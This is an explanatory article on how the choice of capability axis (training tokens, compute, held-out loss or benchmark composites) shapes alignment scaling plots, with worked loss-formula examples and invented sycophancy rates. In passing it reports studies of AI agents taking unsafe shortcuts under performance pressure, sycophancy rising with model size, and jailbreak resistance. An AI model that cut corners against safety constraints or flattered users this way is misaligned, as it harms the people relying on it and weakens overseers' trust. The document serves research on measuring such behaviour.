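# Choosing the capability axis for alignment scaling plots: training steps, compute, loss or benchmark score

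## What an alignment scaling plot is and what its horizontal axis can measure

An alignment scaling plot is a graph that sets a measure of how AI models behave against a measure of how capable they are. Researchers use these plots to see whether a given misbehaviour becomes more common as models become more capable. For example, a researcher might measure sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, in twenty models. The sycophancy rates go on the vertical axis. To place the models along the horizontal axis, the researcher has to order them by capability and decide how far apart they are, and there are several defensible ways to do this.

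Comparisons of small and large models already disagree on whether larger models are safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put AI agents under pressure to meet a performance target and scored whether they took unsafe shortcuts. In 12.5% of cases, the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) behaved safely and the version with 120 billion did not. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe and the smaller one unsafe in 16.2% of cases, while the reverse held in only 1.2%. With two models per developer, these comparisons can show the direction of a trend, but not whether it bends or whether parameter count was the right thing to compare.

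The wider literature is just as mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorted published trends by type of risk and found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic but better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Within several groups of models, size showed no relation to resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Most of these comparisons covered two to five model sizes.

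### Terms

The vertical axis of an alignment scaling plot shows an *alignment metric*, a rate or score that measures behaviour developers want or want to avoid, such as honesty, sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. The horizontal axis, or *capability axis*, shows a proxy for how capable a model is, because no one can measure capability directly.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Running the sycophancy test on forty checkpoints of one model, or on one model at several settings, produces *within-model data*, while running it on forty different finished models produces *cross-model data*. Many finished models belong to a *model family*, a set of models of different sizes that one developer builds with nearly the same data and method, such as Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

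*Pooling* means fitting one curve to within-model and cross-model data together. It gives the fit more points, because a model family rarely has more than a handful of sizes, while a single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints. Pooling makes sense only if a half-trained large model and a finished small model behave alike when they are at the same horizontal position. Points from different models then fall on one curve, which is called *collapse*.

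Canale requires at least five model sizes per family, spanning a hundredfold range and trained on the same data with the same recipe. Pythia, an open series of 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, meets these requirements. Canale would also drop any size that cannot do the task at all, since a very small model does not understand enough to be sycophantic in any interesting sense.

### Training steps and tokens

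A training step is one update of the model's weights, made after the model processes a batch of text. The text is split into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The number of tokens processed is the number of steps times the tokens per batch, so 10,000 steps with batches of two million tokens come to 20 billion tokens. Tokens are the safer unit, because two runs with different batch sizes can have processed very different amounts of text by step 10,000.

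Anyone with the training log and the saved checkpoints can use training steps as the horizontal axis without further measurement, and within one run they order the checkpoints exactly. Between runs, they are nearly useless as a measure of capability. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so the smallest and the largest have the same horizontal position at the end of training.

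### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, in units of floating-point operations (FLOP). For the pretraining of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. So does a model with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The two would share a position on the compute axis, although nothing guarantees that they are equally capable.

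Placing a model on this axis requires only N and D, but developers of closed models often keep them secret. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had to search papers and other public material for these numbers, and could not place GPT-4 on the axis. The formula also leaves out data quality, since training a model on a trillion tokens of badly filtered web text takes as much compute as training it on a trillion good ones.

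### Held-out loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. *Pretraining loss* measures how well it does so on held-out text, which developers kept out of the training data. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "Snow is cold" into three tokens, and the model, predicting each in turn, gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (4.61, 0.69 and 1.61), which is 2.30. Raschka (2026) explains the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and points out that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

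Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.30 = 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss can each be calculated from the other, so Pachocki (2026) treats them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* when proposing them as a measure for comparing models from different developers. *Log-perplexity* is another name for the loss.

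Comparing developers raises a difficulty with tokenizers. Let a second tokenizer cut "Snow" in two, so that the sentence has four tokens, and let the second model give the whole sentence the same probability as before, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. The total is unchanged but now spreads over four tokens, and the loss drops from 2.30 to 1.73. Nothing about the quality of the prediction has improved. The usual remedy is *bits per byte*, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes as

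bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-log units to bits. "Snow is cold" is 12 bytes long, so the first model scores (3 ÷ 12) × (2.30 ÷ 0.693) = 0.83, and the second also scores 0.83.

Bits per byte is an imperfect remedy. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary equal probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would score them equally, but their bits per byte differ. A larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to predict, and these effects don't cancel out. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 scores best. Two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

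Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at models of a single network design that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks, and the strongest correlation was −0.30. But the models were close in ability, with scores that varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as run-to-run noise, so bits per byte could still separate a weak model from a strong one. The result suggests ignoring small gaps in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers. Checkpoints of one model avoid this problem because they share a tokenizer, but a series of releases from one company may use different tokenizers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's published curve does not correct for the new tokenizer that arrived with GPT-4o.

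A researcher using this axis needs the probabilities that each model assigns to a fixed body of text, preferably text newer than any of the training data. These are routine to compute for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but usually only the developer can compute them for closed models.

### Benchmark scores and composites

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is normally the share of tasks a model gets right. Anyone who can run a model can score it, even without knowing how it was trained. But a single benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range of capability, because weak models all score near chance and strong ones all score near 100%.

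A *capability composite* combines many benchmarks into one score. One of the two common ways to compute it is principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the table is redundant. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is called the first principal component, and its value for each model is that model's capability score. Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 models from 21 families and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that their method treats the first three components as measures of capability, without a further step to estimate the abilities underlying the scores.

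Ruan and colleagues' list of benchmarks includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Plotting truthfulness against a composite score that includes this test builds in part of the correlation.

Item-response models come from educational testing, where different pupils sit different exams. They give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model a capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between capability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and, with a slope of 1, about 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Fitting finds the difficulties, slopes and capabilities that together best reproduce all the observed scores. The AI models need not have taken the same benchmarks, provided the sets they took overlap enough.

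The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a composite of this kind. It requires at least four benchmark results per model. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between models are meaningful. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, a model's score can shift slightly when new models or benchmarks are added, even if nobody has retested that model. A plot that uses ECI should therefore give the date of the scores.

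### What moves each axis

Developers improve models in several ways, and no axis reflects them all equally. The table assumes the common conventions that steps and compute cover only pretraining and that loss is measured on the *base model*, the model before *post-training*. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

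| What the developer does | Steps or tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Held-out loss of base model | Benchmark score or composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds parameters, same tokens | No change | Rises in proportion | Falls | Usually rises |
| Adds tokens, same parameters | Rises | Rises in proportion | Falls | Usually rises |
| Improves the data, same amount | No change | No change | Usually falls, most on text like the new data | Usually rises, most on tasks the new data covers |
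| Applies reinforcement learning | No change | No change, unless the plot adds this compute separately | No change | Usually rises |
| Allows longer reasoning before an answer | No change | No change | No change | Usually rises on problems with many steps |

The last two rows cause most of the problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, which is true by construction. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would be worse, because a more useful assistant could appear less capable than its base model. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback predict text less well than their base models, and that further pretraining did not easily restore this ability.

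The amount of capability that the loss axis misses can be roughly estimated. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores as a function of base-model loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the figure does not isolate the effect of any one change.

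The base model and every post-trained version of it therefore share one position on the loss axis of an alignment plot. If reinforcement learning makes the model more sycophantic, the point moves straight up. On a benchmark axis, the point also moves sideways, so the same change can look like part of a capability trend.

### What depends on the choice

The choice of axis affects whether model families can be pooled in a single fit. Ruan and colleagues found that the composite score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, but that the line differs between families because some developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. A plot of sycophancy against compute would therefore show a separate curve for each family even if sycophancy depended only on capability, and a single curve fitted to all the families would describe none of them well. Using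 a shared composite score as the axis removed these differences for task performance, but it may not do so for honesty or sycophancy, which also depend on what each developer chose to reward.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of axis. Canale models the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed safety target as growing like N^α, where N can be parameters, compute or a capability score. If the budget for safety work grows in proportion to N, the work gets relatively easier with scale when α is below 1. In a reanalysis of Pythia classifiers, the compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, with N in parameters. If a model family's training tokens grew in proportion to its parameters, its pretraining compute would grow as N², and the same relation would have an exponent of 0.30 when plotted against pretraining compute.

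A single slope can't always summarise an alignment scaling plot. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that below a critical model size, better reasoning went with worse truthfulness, and that above it both improved together. A straight line through the whole range would have hidden this reversal. The paper's basic measure is the change in one benchmark score divided by the change in another between neighbouring model sizes, which is the local slope of an alignment scaling plot with a benchmark on its horizontal axis.

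The choice of axis also affects how easily the curve can be extended to the next model. A developer knows the compute of its next training run before the run begins, and can usually predict the loss from that. The benchmark score is harder to know in advance, so a forecast on that axis also requires forecasting the next model's score. Extending the fit is also risky on any axis. Canale proves that if the effort is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the exponent that governs large ones, and recommends printing the slope between the two largest sizes next to the overall fit.

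## How a change of axis alters slopes, thresholds and curve shapes

Changing the horizontal axis of an alignment scaling plot moves each point sideways without changing its height. If the points stay in the same order along the new axis, a rising trend still rises, though it may become steeper or curve the other way. If the order changes, a rising trend can become a falling one. The order often changes when the points are models from different developers, but almost never when they are checkpoints from one training run.

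### Within one training run

During a run, steps, tokens and compute all go up together, and held-out loss goes down apart from small fluctuations. Each of these axes is therefore a monotone function of the others: as one rises, another always rises or always falls. Let M be the alignment metric, x the old axis and u the new one, with x = g(u). The chain rule gives the new slope and the new curvature:

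dM/du = (dM/dx) · g′(u)

d²M/du² = (d²M/dx²) · g′(u)² + (dM/dx) · g″(u)

If x = g(u) converts a new capability axis u to the original axis x, the slope against u is the slope against x multiplied by g′(u). When g is increasing, g′(u) is positive and the slope keeps its sign. Loss falls as capability rises, so plots usually reverse that axis. The second derivative also gains a term that depends on g″(u), so a straight line on one axis can be a curve on another.

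To see how large the effect is, one needs a formula for the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and described their final losses by

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the constants and got

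L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

In an invented example, sycophancy depends only on loss. It is 20% at a loss of 2.10 and rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 that the loss falls, so it forms a straight line on the loss axis. As a model with 7 billion parameters trains from 100 billion tokens to 2 trillion, sycophancy rises from 10.4% to 23.5%, and half of that rise is over by about 300 billion tokens. (The formula describes finished runs, so using it for checkpoints is an approximation.) The halfway point is 11% of the way along a token axis, 37% of the way along a logarithmic token axis and 50% of the way along the loss axis. From the same data, someone with the token plot would report that sycophancy is levelling off, and someone with the loss plot would report a constant rate of increase.

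Some features stay the same under any change of axis that keeps the checkpoints in the same order. If sycophancy peaks at the ninth checkpoint, it peaks there on every such axis. A stretch where the metric is constant stays constant, and a true jump between neighbouring checkpoints stays a jump. But the width of a rise depends on the axis, and people usually call a rise sudden because it is narrow.

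Stanford's *Emergent abilities* (2026), a set of lecture slides, has a simple model of this. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, and that the loss per answer token, ℓ, falls as a power of N. The probability of getting one token right is e^−ℓ, so if tokens are independent, the probability of getting T tokens right is e^−Tℓ. Let the answer have 20 tokens and let ℓ halve with every tenfold increase in parameters:

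| Parameters | Loss per answer token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 13.5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 36.8% |

The rise from 1.8% to 36.8% takes up 99% of a linear parameter axis, half of a logarithmic one and only a fifth of the loss axis, although the underlying ℓ does not change abruptly.

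Critics of "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and present in large ones, have argued that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that one of his examples still spikes between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural default because developers increase model size by multiples, as Google did when its PaLM models went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. Both points are fair, but they concern whether a rise is visible, and the width of that rise still depends on the axis.

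### Two models with equal compute

Across training recipes, compute no longer determines loss. Consider again two models that each take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, one with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the other with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The refitted formula gives

- 7 billion parameters: L = 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.066 = 2.065
- 70 billion parameters: L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.153 = 2.052

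The small model is held back more by its size, and the large one more by its short training. With the invented behaviour, their sycophancy rates are 23.5% and 24.8%. Both models used the same compute, so on the compute axis one point is directly above the other and no curve can pass through both. On the loss axis, the points are 0.013 apart and both lie exactly on the line.

The gap is small because both splits use compute inefficiently, one with too many parameters and the other with too many tokens. A model with 28 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens would use the same compute, reach a loss of 2.039 and have a sycophancy rate of 26.1%.

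The order of the first two models also depends on which constants one uses. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, the 7-billion model has a loss of 2.008 and the 70-billion model 2.026, so the smaller model does better. Besiroglu and colleagues trace the difference to the original fitting procedure, which averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them and so made the optimiser stop too early. The published paper also rounded the constants, which made the predictions worse. The refit rests on 240 data points that Besiroglu and colleagues read off a published figure, but it is the better guide. It implies that the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the model they went on to build, whereas the original constants imply about 70. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* lists several later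 works that reused the original constants. An alignment plot that estimates losses from a formula should state which constants it uses.

With more than two models, the trend can change direction when the axis changes. The next table uses the sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues give for four well-known models. The losses are calculated from the refitted formula, as if all four models had used the same data and methods. The sycophancy rates are still invented.

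| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss from formula | Sycophancy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.009 | 29.1% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 | 30.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 32.6% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.995 | 30.5% |

By construction, sycophancy always rises as loss falls. But from Chinchilla to MT-NLG, compute rises by almost half and sycophancy falls by two points, so a researcher who plotted only those two models against compute would report that scale reduces sycophancy. Plotting against training tokens is no better, because GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on the same number of tokens.

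Splits now vary far more than they do in this table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives about 1 token per parameter for Gopher and about 1,875 for the 8-billion version of Llama 3. Recipes also differ in ways that N and D leave out. If a new design needed a third of the old design's compute at every level of loss, a sideways shift on a logarithmic compute axis would align their curves. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, reports that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. In that case, the curves have different slopes and no single shift can align them.

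### The condition for collapse

Write a candidate axis as a function s(N,D). Points from different models collapse onto one curve if the metric depends on N and D only through s, so that M(N,D) = f(s(N,D)) for some function f. Differentiating with respect to N gives f′(s) · ∂s/∂N, and differentiating with respect to D gives f′(s) · ∂s/∂D. Dividing one by the other removes f:

(∂M/∂N) / (∂M/∂D) = (∂s/∂N) / (∂s/∂D)

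So parameters must substitute for tokens at the same rate in the metric as in the axis, throughout the range of models, wherever the derivatives in the denominators aren't zero.

On a token axis, the condition is that adding parameters leaves the metric unchanged. On a compute axis, 1% more parameters must change the metric exactly as much as 1% more tokens. On a loss axis, the ratio of these two effects on the metric must equal the ratio of their effects on the loss, which is a(A/N^a) to b(B/D^b) and varies from model to model. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, 1% more parameters lowers the loss 2.6 times as much as 1% more tokens, while for the 70-billion-parameter model it lowers the loss 0.5 times as much.

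A metric that changes with scale can't satisfy both the compute condition and the loss condition across those two models. The two conditions agree where the ratio is 1, which happens only at the compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a given compute. If every model in a study has that split, each level of compute corresponds to one level of loss, and a smooth curve on one axis is also smooth on the other. The study then can't show which axis the behaviour follows. To show that, it would need to include models with deliberately poor splits.

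The same condition applies to any other input. Post-training leaves base-model loss unchanged, so models fall on a single curve against that loss only if post-training doesn't affect the metric being plotted, which is true of few alignment metrics.

Two models with the same pretraining loss could also score differently on a task because their losses on the task's answers differ. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that pretraining loss averages over every token in every document, while success on a task depends on the loss for that task's answers.

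### Checking collapse with a matched pair

The direct test is to measure the metric on two models with the same s but very different splits. To test collapse on loss, one could compare the 7-billion model at 2 trillion tokens with a 70-billion model at about 161 billion tokens, since the formula gives both a loss of 2.065. If their sycophancy rates differ by more than the measurement error, sycophancy isn't a function of loss alone. If the rates agree, the evidence is weaker, because two models can agree by chance at one loss level. The test therefore needs repeating at other loss levels, on a metric that does change with scale.

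Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. On TruthfulQA, without worked examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6%. This 14-point difference at the same compute means that truthfulness on this test can't be a function of compute alone. The average toxicity score of their unprompted text was nearly the same, at 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla. That is weak evidence that toxicity collapses onto a single curve when plotted against compute, because earlier work had found that toxicity in such text hardly changes with model size, and a metric that hardly changes will appear to collapse on any axis. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the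 same data sources.

Small samples can hide differences between matched models. With 1,000 independent test questions per model and rates around 24%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, too wide to detect the 1.3-point gap between the two equal-compute models in the worked example. Shrinking the margin to 1.3 points would take about 8,300 questions per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions and the analysis compares them question by question.

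Matching on measured loss is also better than matching on the formula's prediction, because the formula is only an approximation. In *Skaling* (2026), an alternative formula in which the effects of parameters and tokens interact cut the error of extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds on one set of training runs.

Checkpoints are a worse problem for the formula. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and time this schedule to the planned length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a checkpoint partway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at that number of tokens. If a researcher plots checkpoints and finished models together against compute, the checkpoints will sit off the finished models' curve even when the behaviour depends only on loss, because their loss is higher than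 that of finished models with the same compute. Plotting against measured loss corrects for this.

### Converting exponents

Many scaling claims are about exponents, and these change with the axis by a simple rule. Suppose a quantity Q grows as N^p and training compute C grows as N^q. Then N grows as C^(1/q), and so

Q grows as C^(p/q)

The value of q is 1 if every model size is trained on the same number of tokens, as in Pythia, and 2 if the number of tokens grows in proportion to parameters.

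Let Q be the compute needed for safety training, and suppose p = 1.5. With q = 1, Q grows as C^1.5, so a tenfold increase in pretraining compute multiplies Q by 32, and safety training takes up a growing share of the compute budget. With the same p but q = 2, Q grows as C^0.75, so a tenfold increase in pretraining compute multiplies Q by 5.6, and safety training's share shrinks.

Developers' recipes have moved between these cases. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best model size grows as about C^0.50, and they compare this with the C^0.73 that researchers recommended in 2020. A quantity that grows as N^1.5 grows as C^1.10 under the 2020 rule, slightly faster than the compute budget, and as C^0.75 under the 2022 rule.

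Canale expresses the same rule as a break-even point, where compute needed for safety training that grows as N^p keeps pace with a budget that grows as N^q when p equals q. In a pilot, Canale measured the compute needed to train sycophancy out of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found an exponent of 0.89 with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27. Against a budget proportional to N, the verdict was "undetermined" because the interval includes 1. Against a budget proportional to N², the break-even point would be 2, and the whole interval would fall below it. But this second comparison reuses the Qwen2.5 exponent, and models trained with proportionally more tokens at each size might need a different amount of correction, so an exponent measured on one family shouldn't be applied to another.

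The unit on the vertical axis can also change the sign of a slope. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer training examples to reduce risky answers to questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions, with the number scaling as N^−0.52, where N is model size. But each example takes compute in proportion to N, which adds 1 to the exponent, so larger models needed more compute in total, scaling as N^0.48.

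We can check the rule against the loss formula. With the refitted constants, the size term falls as N^−0.348 and the compute-optimal N grows as C^0.513, so multiplying the exponents gives a term that falls as C^−0.178. Two papers could therefore report exponents of 0.35 and 0.18 for the same trend if one plotted it against model size and the other against compute.

The conversion works only if a power law relates N and C across the models being compared. Released models with 1 to 1,875 tokens per parameter have no single q, so an exponent fitted to them in N can't be converted to one in C.

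### How one loss threshold becomes many compute thresholds

Suppose a behaviour appears once loss falls below 2.10. (The number is invented, though Du and colleagues observed a threshold near 2.2 for several exam and mathematics tests.) The compute at which a model crosses that line depends on its split:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Compute to reach a loss of 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
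| 1 | 87 billion | 87 billion | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 20 | 13 billion | 267 billion | 2.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1,875 | 3.2 billion | 6.0 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

A split of 20 tokens per parameter needs close to the least compute, and the most compute-intensive of the three splits needs over five times as much. In a plot of released models against compute, some models would show the behaviour and others would not throughout that range, so a sharp threshold would look like a gradual rise.

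Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small uncertainty in the loss threshold makes the compute threshold much more uncertain. If the loss threshold is between 2.05 and 2.15, the compute needed to reach it varies more than sevenfold, even when every model uses the compute-optimal split between parameters and training data.

The compute threshold also falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a threefold rate cuts the threshold to a ninth of its starting value, and a 16-fold rate cuts it to less than half a percent. Unlike the earlier estimate, the higher one includes gains from post-training, so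 it applies to a threshold on a capability score but is a poor guide to a threshold on base-model loss.

Laws that set compute thresholds also depend on how well compute tracks capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Reasoning-focused post-training and synthetic data have since made it a weaker proxy.

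### Why "accelerating" needs meaningful units

Suppose three models have capability scores of 130, 140 and 150 and misbehave in 10%, 20% and 40% of tests. The slope is 1 percentage point per unit of capability between the first two and 2 points per unit between the last two, so misbehaviour seems to accelerate. If the third model scored 160 instead, the models would stay in the same order, but both slopes would be 1 and misbehaviour would no longer seem to accelerate.

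An *ordinal scale* only ranks models by capability. On an *interval scale*, differences are also comparable, as with temperature in degrees, where going from 10 to 20 is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale is enough to support the claim that more capable models misbehave more often. The claim that misbehaviour is accelerating with capability requires an interval scale, because it compares differences along the axis.

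Tokens and FLOP pass this test as amounts of text and arithmetic. Loss passes as a measure of prediction, because a fall of 0.1 always divides perplexity by about 1.11. None of them is an interval scale of capability, because nobody has shown that equal steps in compute or loss are equal steps in capability.

The composite in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so a straight line against log compute would be a finding and not something built into the scores. But the spacing between scores still depends on the S-shaped curve that an item-response model assumes. A curve of another shape could keep the AI models in nearly the same order and space them differently. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and an error of that size would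 considerably change the slopes in the three-model example.

Claims about the speed of AI progress depend on the scale in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability over time and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. One of the three was the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon to make the trend roughly linear. Growth from one hour to two, four and eight over equal periods is acceleration on the raw scale but constant progress on the logarithmic scale. Even with the logarithm, the size of the speed-up varies by measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a speed-up of 90% on the ECI, starting in April 2024,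 and 40% on METR's measure, starting in October 2024.

Three of the four measures show an acceleration, which makes it more likely that something changed in 2024, but they don't establish the size of the change. These three, which include the ECI and the time horizon, lean towards programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted in training. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

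Reporting the slope in the units of the plot's axes can avoid much of this. For example, anyone with the models can check the claim that sycophancy rose by 3 points over one tenfold increase in training compute and by 6 points over the next. Saying that sycophancy accelerated with capability would also require evidence that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability.

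## Controlled pretraining runs: do models with equal loss perform alike?

If models with equal held-out loss also get the same test scores, checkpoints and finished models can share one curve on a loss axis. Checking this requires training runs that differ in model size and training length but little else. Studies from 2022 and 2024 compared such runs and found that models with equal loss usually performed alike. Later work varied the training data, network design or fine-tuning and found cases where models with equal loss performed differently. Nearly all of this evidence concerns capabilities, such as answering exam questions, so applying it to honesty or sycophancy requires further assumptions.

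### OPT checkpoints at equal perplexity

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied 147 checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of open models. The checkpoints came from models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. They tested each checkpoint on 74 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, with two worked examples in the prompt. The model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

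Xia and colleagues then plotted average accuracy against four horizontal axes:

| Horizontal axis | What the curves for the six sizes do |
|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | Largely overlap |
| Training compute | Separate, with smaller models ahead at equal compute (except the 125-million model) |
| Training tokens | Separate, with larger models ahead |
| Training steps | Separate, with larger models ahead |

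At equal compute, smaller models perform better because larger ones have been trained on far less text. Batch size also distorts comparisons by training step, since OPT's 13-billion-parameter model processed eight times as many tokens per step as the 125-million-parameter model.

Averaging over 74 tests hides a lot of noise. Accuracy on individual tests fluctuated considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint, although it still roughly followed perplexity. An alignment plot usually shows one metric, so its points will probably scatter more like those of a single test than like the average.

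Xia and colleagues also looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. They tried ordinary text with random words swapped in, and wrong answers to the BIG-Bench questions. Larger models predicted both better. Accuracy improved only because the probability of right answers eventually rose faster than that of wrong ones. A model with lower loss can therefore assign higher probability to false statements as well as true ones.

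They did find such text by generating it. At each position, they chose among the tokens that the 125-million-parameter model considered more likely than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The result was mostly grammatical but made little sense or described unlikely events, and Xia and colleagues call it hallucinated. Early in training, models of all sizes got better at predicting this text. The 125-million-parameter model stayed at that stage, while the larger models later gave the text lower probability.

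On this text, models with equal validation perplexity no longer performed alike. This exception matters because it is the closest the study comes to an alignment metric such as honesty. Xia and colleagues built the text to bring out a difference between two models, so it is unclear how often such exceptions occur. But the effect is not limited to those two models, since three OPT sizes not used to generate the text showed the same trend with size, as did GPT-Neo, a separate model family.

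### Thirty-one models trained on one corpus

Du and colleagues trained their own models, so they could vary size and training length separately. They trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the roughly 200 checkpoints on six English and six Chinese datasets. Their horizontal axis was training loss rather than held-out loss, but the two should be close because 93% of the documents appeared only once in training.

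On each dataset, the points from the three models fell on one curve. Du and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the score rises every time the loss falls. It was −0.996 on both TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description. The weakest correlation was −0.804, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they plotted the same checkpoints against compute, the three models had separate curves on most datasets.

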